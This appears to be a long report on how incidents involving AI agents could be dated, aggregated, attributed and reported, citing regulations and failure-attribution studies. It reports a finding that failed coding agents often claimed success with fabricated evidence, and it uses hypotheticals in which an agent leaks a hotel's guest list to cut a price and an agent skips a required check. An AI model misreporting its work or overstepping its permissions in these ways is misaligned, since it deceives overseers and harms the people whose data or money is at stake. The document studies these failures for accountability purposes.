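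Suppose a fault in a bank's payment agent interrupts transfers on 12 January, 3 March and 20 May. Each time, it affects a different 4% of clients and costs the bank €40,000. After the March failure the totals are 8% and €80,000, so the bank has nothing to report. The May failure raises the totals to 12% and €120,000, which passes both thresholds. If the bank notices the pattern at its monthly check on 1 June and classifies the series as major that day, it has four hours from classification to notify its regulator.

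Harm began on 12 January, the series became reportable on 20 May, and the reporting clock started on 1 June. A report needs all three dates. The EU's reporting template makes it easy to omit the first, because it defines the detection date for recurring incidents as the day the firm detected the latest incident.

The network-security rule is similar but narrower. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies the EU's NIS2 Directive to cloud services, online marketplaces, social networks and some other digital businesses. It also combines incidents that occur at least twice in six months with the same apparent root cause. However, the combined incidents can meet only one criterion, a direct financial loss to the company above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If a marketplace's agent overcharges a million customers by €1 each, the customers lose €1 million, but the marketplace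 has no loss to count until it pays refunds. A rule for AI agents should also count losses to other people.

US law on hazardous chemicals uses a much shorter period and applies whatever the cause. A person in charge of a plant must notify the National Response Center immediately after learning that the plant has released a reportable quantity within any 24-hour period. For benzene, that quantity is 10 pounds. If a plant leaks 3 pounds at 08:00, 4 pounds at 14:00 and 5 pounds at 20:00, the evening leak brings the total to 12 pounds and creates the duty to report, although the contamination began at 08:00.

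The 24-hour period is simple to apply, but an agent could stay below a daily limit indefinitely. The purchasing agent that spent €990 a day would never exceed a daily threshold of €1,000, even though it overspent its monthly budget by €6,780. The six-month period in the EU's rules covers harm that builds up more slowly, but it leads to disputes about root causes. Two errors by the same agent may involve the same model but result from different instructions, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is one cause or two.

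American chemical law also has a special procedure for standing conditions. A plant with a continuous, stable release can report it once by telephone and follow up in writing, instead of calling every day. The plant must establish the release's normal range from 24-hour totals over the previous year, and notify the authorities immediately if a release rises above the top of that range. This is close to what Gomez and colleagues propose for AI, but it has the useful addition that the authorities learn about steady harm at the beginning, even if it never gets worse.

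Medical-device manufacturers must look for trends. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. They compare the figures with the frequency they foresaw in their technical documentation. They must specify the statistical method and observation period beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient test after complaints arrive. In the United States, a manufacturer has five working days to report if trend analysis shows that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

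| Rule | Period | What makes the series reportable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU financial firms | Six months | The event that brings the total past the thresholds |
| EU network security | Six months | The event that brings the company's losses past the threshold |
| US chemical releases | 24 hours | The release that brings the total to the reportable quantity |
| EU medical devices | Set by the manufacturer | The detection of a significant increase |

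None of these rules starts the reporting clock at the first event, and for good reason. On 12 January the bank couldn't have known that two more failures would follow. But the first event should stay in the record as the onset, because it shows how long the fault lasted. (Courts have their own rules for claims about repeated wrongs.)

Aggregation within one organisation can also miss harm spread across many. Suppose an agent's error costs each of 1,000 firms €600. Each firm would see only a trivial loss, but the total would be €600,000. The agent's provider is the only party likely to see the pattern, if its customers tell it about their losses. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most early warning signs and have the least incentive to report them. An aggregation rule for agents should therefore apply to providers as well as deployers, and cover all deployments of the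 same agent.

### A cumulative-sum test

To report a trend, a company needs a way to tell a real increase from a bad week. One of the oldest is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up small excesses over time, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm even if no single week would.

Suppose a travel company normally receives four complaints a week about its booking agent. Each week it updates a running total, S, from the number of complaints, x:

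S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 4 − 1)

The 4 is the baseline, the normal number of complaints a week. The 1 allows for ordinary variation, so only complaints beyond five a week increase the total. The "max" keeps the total from falling below zero, because otherwise a run of good weeks could hide a later increase. The company investigates when S exceeds 8.

| Week | Complaints | Calculation | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
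| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 + 7 − 5 = 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 + 8 − 5 = 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 + 9 − 5 = 12 | 12 |

The alarm comes in week 8 because the total must exceed 8, and in week 7 it only equals 8. The company estimates the onset as the week after S was last zero. That was week 3, so the increase probably began in week 4.

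A duty to report within 15 days of awareness should start with the alarm in week 8, since 15 days from the start of week 4 would run out in week 6, before the alarm. The report should give week 4 as the estimated onset of the increase, but not as the onset of all harm from the agent, because 12 customers had already complained by then.

Week 4 is also only an estimate. If complaints arrive independently at an average of four a week, about one normal week in five will have six or more. So the agent may have worked normally in week 4 and started failing in week 5. Its logs might make it possible to tell which happened, for example if they record that the provider updated the agent on the Monday of week 5.

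#### False alarms

A lower threshold detects harm sooner but causes more false alarms. Under the same assumption about normal complaints, chance alone would push S above the threshold of 8 about once every five years. If the company lowered the threshold to 4, it would get its alarm in week 6, two weeks sooner, but it would also get a false alarm about every 40 weeks.

A company can tolerate one false alarm every five years from an agent, but a regulator that received alarms from 260 such agents would see about one false alarm a week. This is a good reason for an alarm to trigger an investigation rather than an immediate duty to report. The law would then also need to limit how long the investigation can take, or companies could delay reports by investigating slowly.

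Real complaints arrive less regularly than this calculation assumes. A newspaper story about the agent might prompt 20 customers to complain in the same week about bookings from months earlier. S would then rise because people had learned where to complain, and the estimated onset would be the week of the story. Using the date of the booking instead of the date of the complaint reduces this error, but recent weeks will then show too few complaints until the late ones arrive.

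#### The choice of baseline

A small change in the baseline can move both dates. With the other settings unchanged, the eight weeks of complaints give these results:

| Baseline | Alarm | Estimated onset of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Week 6 | Week 4 |
| 4 | Week 8 | Week 4 |
| 5 | None by week 8 | Week 5, if an alarm follows |
| 6.1, the average of all eight weeks | None by week 8 | Week 6, if an alarm follows |

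The bottom row shows what happens if the company includes the bad weeks in its baseline. A baseline that updates automatically can do this gradually, so that a slow deterioration never raises an alarm. A company that prefers not to report also has a reason to argue for a high baseline. The medical-device rule is a good model because the manufacturer has to commit itself in advance.

A new agent has no past complaints to use as a baseline. If the company uses the agent's first three months, the baseline will include the effects of any fault present at launch. The company could instead use the complaint rate from when employees did the work, to test whether the agent is doing worse than they did. But that rate is a poor baseline if the old process was itself harmful, as it was in the Dutch benefits case, which involved years of wrongful accusations.

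#### Growth in use

An increase in complaints may mean only that more people are using the agent. Suppose the booking agent handled 1,000 bookings in each of the first three weeks, then 1,500, 1,750, 2,000, 1,750 and 2,250 in the next five, and that from week 4 onwards the company received exactly four complaints per 1,000 bookings. The agent was no worse than before, and a cumulative-sum test on that rate would have stayed at zero.

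However, the number of people harmed did rise. The company received 37 complaints in the last five weeks, compared with the 20 expected from its earlier level of use. The rate is the better measure for finding a fault in the agent, but the total also matters for deciding whether regulators should care, since an agent with a constant error rate can do enormous damage when its use grows a hundredfold. The company should monitor both and record which one triggered the alert. Investigators can try to match the onset of an increase in the rate with a change to the agent. When harm grows only because of wider use, there may be no such change, and the most useful date is when the total passed a fixed ceiling.

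The same distinction applies to ChatGPT's distressed users. If the number of users doubled while the share with risk factors stayed at 0.07%, twice as many people would need help, even though the model had not changed.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

People harmed by an agent often can't tell whether anyone else has had the same problem. A customer who loses €40 sees only one refusal, and a job applicant sees only one rejection. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that some problems become visible only when somebody deliberately combines individual reports. Many reporting systems don't do this, and they appear to have had little influence beyond individual complaints.

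*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for combining individual reports. It tests whether a group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of all users. Suppose 10% of the refund agent's customers write in Polish. If the threshold is set at twice a group's share of customers, the test raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough that Polish speakers send more than 20% of the complaints.

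A high share of complaints doesn't prove a high rate of harm, because some groups may complain more readily. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. Suppose a group sends at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to harm is at most 1.25 times the average. The group's true risk is then at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 / 1.25). This result depends on the assumption about reporting, which the complaints can't confirm. If Polish speakers were twice as likely as others to report a wrongful refusal, the same data would be consistent with no extra risk.

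The database's operator can repeat the test after every new report. Ordinary significance tests become unreliable if someone keeps checking until a result looks significant, so Dai and colleagues use tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One of them works like a series of bets that the next report will come from a particular group. The gambler can't expect to profit unless the group is overrepresented, so large winnings are evidence that the group is overrepresented. The cumulative-sum test has no such limit and will produce a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

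The researchers tested how quickly their method could have found a known problem, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They applied it to reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the order they arrived. They compared 29 groups by age and sex, allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, and began with a factor of 2. Below are the total number of reports received and the date in 2021 when each version of the test would have raised an alarm.

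| Test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple count, approximate limit on false alarms | 34 reports, 22 February | 256 reports, 10 May |
| Simple count, strict limit | 69 reports, 28 March | 530 reports, 30 May |
| Betting | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |

Every version correctly identified young men as being at higher risk, from fewer than 70 reports. The test was retrospective, though, and the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that a database's operator could have learned where to look from case studies published in early 2021. Someone monitoring a new kind of agent might have to search for thousands of possible problems, and would then need more evidence before raising an alarm about any of them.

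The alarm dates are a poor guide to when the harm began. For young men, the three tests raised alarms up to 34 days apart using the same reports. With a factor of 3, the fastest test would have raised its alarm on 30 March instead of 22 February. The vaccine and its effects were the same in each case. Incident records should therefore list an alarm from this method as the detection date, not the onset date.

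The method still works when use grows. If twice as many people use the refund agent and the mix of customers stays the same, so does each group's expected share of the complaints. But the operator must know that mix and update it when it changes. During the vaccination campaign, the United States authorised vaccines for 12- to 15-year-olds only in May, so an accurate baseline for teenagers had to change too. For an agent, the provider or deployer usually holds these figures, and anyone running an outside database would need access to them.

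The method would miss a fault that harms everyone equally. If the refund agent began refusing valid claims from all its customers, complaints would increase without any group becoming overrepresented. A cumulative-sum test on the complaint rate would catch that fault. But it might miss one that affects only the 10% of customers who write in Polish, because their extra complaints could be too few to stand out from the normal variation in the total.

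An alarm about a particular group also helps investigators find the onset. If the test flags Polish speakers, the travel company can search its logs for the first valid claim in Polish that the agent refused. That takes much less work than reviewing every refusal since launch. If the company still has the logs, the search may lead to a date months before the first complaint.

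## When agents hand work to other agents

The travel company can search for the first wrongly refused Polish-language claim because it holds all of its agent's logs. But when agents pass work to one another, the instruction, the error, the failed check and the loss can each be in a different company's records.

Since 2025, researchers have studied part of this problem under the name "failure attribution". They try to find the agent and the step that made a group of agents fail at a task. They disagree about what counts as the failing step, and the definition used can change which company is blamed and shift the onset date by several days.

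### An oven for a hotel

Suppose a hotel manager needs a new oven, and four agents run by four companies handle the purchase.

| Step | Time | Who acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mon 1 June, 14:00 | Hotel manager | Asks for an oven costing no more than €12,000, including installation |
| 2 | Mon 1 June, 14:01 | Agent A, the hotel's rented assistant | Records the limit as €12,000 before installation |
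| 3 | Mon 1 June, 14:02 | Agent A | Chooses an oven for €11,800 plus €2,300 for installation, and sends the details and the manager's message to agent B |
| 4 | Mon 1 June, 14:03 | Agent B, from an accounting service | Has the job of checking purchases against the manager's message, but approves this one |
| 5 | Mon 1 June, 14:04 | Agent C, from a buying service | Orders the oven |
| 6 | Wed 3 June, 10:00 | Agent D, from a payment company | Pays the supplier €14,100 |

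The hotel pays €2,100 more than the manager allowed. The supplier accepts free cancellations until the payment clears, but nobody cancels.

The first outside effect is C's order on Monday, and the first damage is the payment on Wednesday. The first deviation could be step 2, when A misread the limit, or step 3, when it first acted on the misreading. None of these moments determines which of the four companies should explain what went wrong.

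### Definitions of the failing step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest is the failing step. Correcting either A's misreading or B's approval would have kept the hotel within its limit. The misreading came first, so the failing step is step 2.

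This definition suits developers, who want to repair a fault at its source. But it is unclear how much of the later run an investigator may change. Zhang and colleagues leave everything before the corrected step unchanged and adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this could make a harmless slip decisive. Suppose A had first opened the wrong catalogue, noticed and closed it. If an investigator corrects that slip and every later action, the purchase succeeds.

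*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking for the earliest step that introduced an error that mattered to the failure and was still unrepaired at the end. In a handoff, if an agent faithfully carries out an instruction that already contains the error, the failing step is the instruction. If the instruction was sound and the recipient departed from it, the failing step is the recipient's. A later checker's failure to notice the error doesn't change which step failed, so in the oven case it is again step 2.

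Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, start from inevitability. The failing step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation ends in failure:

t* = the smallest t such that all feasible continuations from step t fail

They add that if a later agent was explicitly responsible for checking and correcting an error, the failing step is the one where that agent missed it. They reason that the system could still recover until the check failed. In the oven case, the failing step is therefore step 4, and agent B is responsible.

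The paper's refinement and its formula can give different results. After B's approval, C could still have compared the price with the manager's message, or the manager could have read the order confirmation and cancelled, so failure was not yet inevitable. It became inevitable at step 6, when the payment cleared and the right to cancel ended. If the supplier had treated every order as final, failure would have become inevitable at step 5. Step 4 would satisfy the formula only if C automatically ordered whatever B approved and nobody could stop or cancel the order.

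| Definition | Failing step | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure | 2 | A |
| Earliest relevant error that nobody repaired | 2 | A |
| Inevitable failure, with the rule for missed checks | 4 | B |
| Strictly inevitable failure | 6, or 5 if orders are final | D, or C |

The bottom row shows why the refinement is needed. Chen and colleagues assign responsibility to the agent that acts at the failing step, so the strict formula would assign it to D, which only paid a bill that another agent had approved. Strict inevitability is close to this report's point of no return. It helps determine when someone could last have prevented the loss, but it doesn't reliably identify who made the mistake.

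The rule for missed checks depends on what each agent was supposed to do, which firms can settle by contract but often leave vague. It would also let A's provider shift the blame for careless work by arranging for somebody else to check it. An incident report should record both the error and the missed check, with the time and agent for each.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that components can cause an incident through their interaction even when each works as expected. Suppose the hotel's limit is €12,000, and each of three agents may exceed the figure it receives by 5%. If all three do, the final price is €13,892, even though no agent broke its own rule. Removing any one agent's margin would lower the price only to €13,230, still above the limit.

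### Measuring the chance of recovery

Nobody can examine every possible continuation, so strict inevitability is impossible to verify in practice. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate it by experiment. They took failed runs by single coding agents, restored the computer to its state after a given step, and restarted the agent from there many times. The share of restarts that succeed gives V(t), the chance of success after step t. The damage done by a step is the fall in that chance:

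drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the drops in the chance of success add up to the chance at the start, so each step can be assigned a share of the responsibility. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the researchers can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays below 15%.

The same calculation would work for a chain of agents. Suppose the oven purchase starts with a 90% chance of staying within the limit, and B catches two out of three errors like A's. If B catches the error, the chance returns to 90%. If B misses it, there is a 5% chance that somebody else will notice.

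| After step | Chance of success | Drop in percentage points | Share of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 62% | 28 | 31% |
| 3 | 62% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 57 | 63% |
| 5 | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 1 | 1% |

B's missed check is both the decisive step and the point of no return, but A still has nearly a third of the responsibility. This split seems fairer than giving all of it to one agent.

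However, the result depends on how reliable the checker usually is. If B caught only one error in twenty, the chance of success after step 2 would already be about 9%, and A's misreading would become the decisive step. B's share would fall from 63% to about 5%, because B would rarely have caught the error anyway. An accounting service could therefore reduce its share of the blame by selling a worse checker. The measurement can show where a purchase was lost, but a court or regulator would still have to decide how well B should have worked.

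It also takes many restarts. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 for each of 47 failed runs, and could exactly reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs they tried to replay. They worked with software tasks in sealed environments. Nobody could restart the oven purchase hundreds of times with a real supplier, and a simulation would need working copies of agents that belong to four companies.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, use a less demanding method, in which people read the record of a run and mark three moments instead of one. They studied 1,184 failed runs, also by single coding agents. By step 7, half of the runs had made the decisive error. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. Among runs that showed a visible sign of trouble, half had done so by about step 16. Zhao and colleagues note that "unrecoverable" means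 only that they saw no recovery. Their three markers roughly correspond to the error, the point of no return and the earliest chance of detection, so a report that used them would date each separately instead of merging them into a single failing step.

### How often AI can find the step

Finding the step by hand is slow, so most of these researchers have tested whether a language model can find it from the record. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. In 2025, their best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and their best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

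GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was better at finding the agent when it read the whole record at once, and the step when it read one step at a time. Neither method was much use for dating events. A random choice of step would have been right 11.6% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the records were partly to blame. Who&When contains what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. They estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the failing step from those records. In April 2026 they published TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records. On this set, the best method using only the records found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the method could also rerun part of the task to test its guesses, it found the right step in 33.3%.

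Part of the improvement over 2025 comes from different test conditions. The TraceElephant figures come from trials in which the model was given the correct answer to the task, while the Who&When figures are averages of trials with and without it. Without the answer, step accuracy on TraceElephant fell to 26.1%, or 27.6% with reruns. In a better comparison, within TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, and the same method found the right step in 17% of cases instead of 30%.

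Newer models do much better on the old Who&When dataset. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to name the failing step in each record. The best result was 52.4% on short records, which average nine steps, and 39.3% on longer ones, which average 29. They found that small models often represent the right step internally without naming it. For one small model, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity found the step in 47.6% of short records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

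In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reported a method in *CoLFA* that works backwards from the final result through handoffs and through numbers or phrases that reappear in several agents' records. The table compares its results with the earlier results.

| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step | Correct answer supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% | In half of the trials |
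| TraceElephant, full records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% | Yes |
| TraceElephant, with reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% | Yes |
| LongRCA, August 2026 | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% | No |
| Who&When, November 2026 | 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% | Yes |
| LongRCA, November 2026 | 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% | No |

The LongRCA rows are probably the best guide to real incidents. LongRCA's records average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the error. On a sample of 200 failures, the best combination of method and model found the step where the error occurred in 31.5% of cases. The figures for identifying the agent at fault are less impressive than they look, because always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time.

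An error of a few steps may not matter for a reporting deadline. Steps 2 to 5 of the oven purchase took three minutes, so a model that chose any of them would give the right day. But confusing step 5 with step 6 would move the date from Monday to Wednesday. Naming the wrong agent is worse, because the investigator would then go to the wrong company. A regulator could reasonably use these tools to decide which records to read first, but not to fill in the date on a form.

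### Disagreement between human annotators

These tests treat the step that human experts chose as the right answer, but experts often disagree. The three annotators of Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined part of the dataset and found 14 cases with uncertain labels. One cause was that agents made several attempts at the task in a single session, so each attempt could have its own failing step.

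Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was lower on LongRCA's long records. Two people independently annotating the same failure named the same role in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

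People agree more about agents that write code. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 on the earliest decisive error, on a similar scale. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.94, but their annotators started from a language model's draft, which may have raised their agreement.

Using several AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *ReCast* (2026) used three judges on 1,496 failures, and all three chose the same step in 766. In another 384, the judges reached no majority and people had to decide. Shen and colleagues compared judges' answers with their own measurements of the chance of success, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it dropped most. This comparison is a little unfair, because they had asked the judges for the earliest mistake, which need not be the one that does the most damage. But about two-thirds of the steps the judges named showed no drop in the chance of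 success.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as information about the failure. This approach also makes sense for incident reports. If one investigator blames A's misreading and another blames B's approval, they probably agree on the facts but use different definitions. A form with room for both steps would preserve more of their findings than choosing one by vote.

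### Failing a task and harming someone

All of these studies look for the cause of a failed task, but the failure may not have harmed anyone. The failures they examine are wrong answers to test questions, software that doesn't pass its tests, and faulty plans for trips that nobody took. If D had blocked the oven payment, the agents would have failed at their task, but the hotel would have kept its money.

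Agents can also cause harm while succeeding at their task. Suppose C buys an oven for €11,000 including installation, and gets the low price by giving the supplier a list of the hotel's guests. This violates the guests' privacy, but the hotel has its oven within the limit, so the task succeeded and there is no failing step under any of the definitions above.

An investigator can fix this by changing the outcome in the definition, asking which correction would have prevented the disclosure of the guest list rather than which would have made the task succeed. The correction belongs at the step where C sent the list. If the same purchase both went over budget and exposed the guests, the investigator would need to ask the question separately for each harm.

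An error isn't a reliable sign of harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs by research agents, and Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. A rule that dated harm from an agent's first error would therefore assign a start date to many runs that caused no harm. An error belongs in an incident record only after an investigator has connected it with a harm.

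### Records that stop at a company's boundary

Chen and colleagues argue that developers should work from full records, because they usually have them. They no longer do once a task passes from one company to another. The accounting service can see everything that B received and wrote, but it may have only the final order from C. Each company is in roughly the same position as a researcher using Who&When, because it can see the outputs of other companies' agents but not their inputs.

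Whether an agent is at fault can depend on inputs missing from the record. In the oven case, A sent B the manager's message, so B had what it needed to notice the mistake. If A had sent only its own summary, with a limit of €12,000 before installation, B would have been correct to approve the purchase at €11,800. Under the rule for missed checks, B is at fault only if it had the manager's message. Its output is "approved" either way, so an investigator can't tell which version happened without seeing what B received.

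Each company also tends to trace the problem only as far back as the input it received. The buying service would find that C ordered an approved oven and conclude that the error arrived with B's approval. The accounting service would trace it to the details that A sent. Only A's provider has a record of the misreading at step 2. If the provider had deleted that record, step 3 would be the earliest provable step, and the report should give the date as "no later than" 14:02 on Monday.

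#### Clocks that disagree

Even complete records can give the wrong sequence of events if the companies' clocks differ. Suppose C's clock is 70 seconds slow. B's log shows the approval at 14:03:00, and C's log shows the order at 14:02:50. C appears to have ordered the oven ten seconds before B approved it, so an investigator who trusted the times would wrongly blame the buying service for ignoring the check.

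Messages can establish the sequence of events when the agents' clocks disagree. If C's log shows the order after B's approval, then C waited for the check. C can't have received the approval before B sent it, so C's clock must be at least ten seconds behind B's. It helps if every message has an identifier that both sender and recipient keep, because approvals for similar ovens are otherwise easy to confuse.

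A difference between clocks occasionally changes the date, if an order goes out just before midnight or the companies record local times in different countries.

### Whose awareness counts

When a chain of agents fails, the companies involved usually learn of it on different days. Suppose a law required a report on the oven within 15 days of awareness. On Friday 5 June, the accounting service finds in a routine review that B approved a purchase above the limit. On Tuesday 9 June, the hotel's bookkeeper notices the payment. On Friday 12 June, the hotel tells A's provider.

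| Company | Becomes aware | Deadline from its own awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting service (B) | 5 June | 20 June |
| Hotel | 9 June | 24 June |
| A's provider | 12 June | 27 June |

If the accounting service's knowledge started the clock for everyone, A's provider would have until 20 June, eight days after it heard. If each company's clock starts with its own knowledge, every company gets the full 15 days. But the news can take a week at each step, and the company best able to fix the fault may be the last to hear.

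The AI Act leaves this unclear even for one provider and one deployer. The oven chain has more companies, and some may have no contract with one another. The accounting service might know about the error on 5 June without knowing which company had supplied A.

Sometimes no company knows enough by itself. In the version where A sends B only a summary, the hotel manager knows the true limit and the payment company knows the total, but on 3 June nobody has compared the two figures. A regulator could treat the companies as having pooled their knowledge from that day. This would encourage them to share information, but it would also hold each company responsible for facts in files it had no right to open. Pooling is easier to justify within one company, or where a contract already gives the companies access to each other's records.

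A better rule for separate companies would start each company's clock when that company learns of the incident, and set a short deadline for warning others, like the duty that EU data protection law places on firms that process data for others. For agents, the duty should run in both directions along the chain. If the accounting service had one day to warn the companies on either side of it, A's provider and the buying service would both have known by Saturday 6 June. The warning could be brief, since its purpose is to get the others to check their logs before deleting them.

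An agent's message shouldn't be enough to show whether a company was aware. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed coding runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, usually at or after the point where it could no longer recover. The hotel might have received a message on Monday that its oven was "within budget". That could explain why nobody looked until 9 June, but a careful company would still have checked the €14,100 payment against its limit.

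One failure may also produce reports to different authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the EU's AI Office, while other providers report to national regulators. If A and B were both high-risk, and only A ran on its provider's own model, the AI Office could receive a report dating the failure to step 2 while a national regulator received one dating it to step 4. Without a shared reference number, the two authorities might count the reports as separate incidents.

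### What to record about delegation

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. Several items concern delegation, and each would answer a question about the oven.

| Record | Question it would answer |
| --- | --- |
| Full delegation chain, back to the person or agent that started it | Did the order come from the manager or from another agent? |
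| Identity and permissions behind each action | Did C buy the oven with the hotel's account or its own? |
| Trust boundaries between agents | Was C supposed to rely on B's approval without checking it? |
| All messages between agents | Did B receive the manager's message or only A's summary? |
| Planned and actual arrangement of agents | Did B take part in this purchase, or did A skip the check? |
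| Coordination protocols and their versions | Could a message have lost part of the manager's instruction on the way? |

An agent may choose its helpers while it works, so the actual arrangement can differ from the planned one. A diagram in the hotel's contract could show B checking every purchase even though A sent this purchase straight to C. The error would then be A's decision to bypass B, rather than a failure by B to catch the problem.

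The identity behind an action matters most when several agents share an account. If A, B and C all used the manager's login, the supplier's records would show three visits by the manager but not which agent placed the order. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of whether each agent acted with a user's access or under its own identity.

Their list covers security incidents, in which an attacker compromises the agent. They suggest that the description of the agent could also be used for incidents without an attacker. The oven case supports this, since every question in the table arises from an ordinary mistake. To establish when each step happened, investigators would also need to know how far each company's clock was from a common standard.

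There is some evidence that records of handoffs help. Luo and colleagues used them, along with repeated details, to choose which steps a language model should read closely. Giving the model less to read in this way raised step accuracy on LongRCA slightly, from 20.7% with details of every step to 23.6% with the selection.

Companies have good reasons not to share all of this. The messages between A and C might reveal what the hotel pays other suppliers, and a stolen access token could let someone else place orders. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information in its report. They therefore distinguish between what a company should log and what it should disclose. The accounting service could log B's full input but tell a regulator only that it included the manager's message and when that message arrived. The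 other companies in the chain would then have to trust that the log is genuine, which is one reason Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store an agent's context in a tamper-resistant form.

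## When harm begins for liability and insurance

A complete and genuine log lists dated events, but a court must still decide which event started the limitation period, and an insurer must decide which events fell within its policy. Judges developed most of the existing rules in cases about industrial disease and workplace discrimination, so lawyers will have to apply them to AI agents by analogy.

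### An overcharge repeated 36 times

Suppose a software company lets an agent handle its billing. On the last day of each month from January 2026 to December 2028, the agent charges one customer €100 too much. The customer discovers this on 15 March 2029 and sues the same day. The overcharges total €3,600, and the limitation period is three years.

| Rule | Time runs from | Customer recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
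| First damage, with the whole series as one claim | 31 January 2026 | €0 |
| Separate acts | The day of each charge | €3,400 |
| Continuing wrong | 31 December 2028, the last charge | €3,600 |
| Discovery | 15 March 2029 | €3,600 |

If the limitation period starts with the first charge, it expired on 31 January 2029, six weeks before the customer sued. If each charge starts its own period, the customer loses only the claims for the charges of 31 January and 28 February 2026.

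The continuing-wrong and discovery rules give the same result here, but not if the customer takes much longer to notice. In the next table, the customer always sues on the day of discovery.

| Discovery and lawsuit | First damage | Separate acts | Continuing wrong | Discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March 2029 | €0 | €3,400 | €3,600 | €3,600 |
| 15 March 2031 | €0 | €1,000 | €3,600 | €3,600 |
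| 15 March 2032 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €3,600 |

By March 2032 the last overcharge is more than three years old, so a claim is still in time only under the discovery rule. The rule that applies depends on the country, the type of claim, and sometimes how the agent made its mistake.

### Damage that nobody can detect

The harshest rule starts the limitation period when damage occurs, even if nobody could have known about it. The best-known example is the House of Lords' *Cartledge v E. Jopling & Sons Ltd* (1963), about steel dressers who developed the lung disease pneumoconiosis from inhaling dust at work. According to a summary of the case, *Cartledge v E Jopling and Sons Ltd*, the men sued on 1 October 1956 but couldn't show that any breach of duty after 1 October 1950 had contributed to their illness. The limitation period was six years, so they lost.

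Lord Reid, one of the judges, explained that a claim arises, and the limitation period starts, as soon as a wrongful act causes more than negligible injury. He called this "unreasonable and unjustifiable in principle", because a worker who had regular X-rays could still lose most or all of the limitation period before a doctor saw any sign of injury. He would have preferred the period to start when the worker discovered the injury or reasonably could have. But Parliament had made exceptions only for fraud and mistake, which implied no exception for hidden injury.

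Members of Parliament were already debating the "unfortunate defect" in May 1963 and changed the law that year (Hansard, 1963). In England today, a person with a hidden injury has three years from learning of it to sue. For other hidden damage caused by negligence, claimants have six years from the damage or three years from learning of it, whichever ends later, but no more than 15 years from the negligent act. A contract claim normally expires six years after the breach, even if nobody has noticed it, with exceptions for fraud, concealment and mistake.

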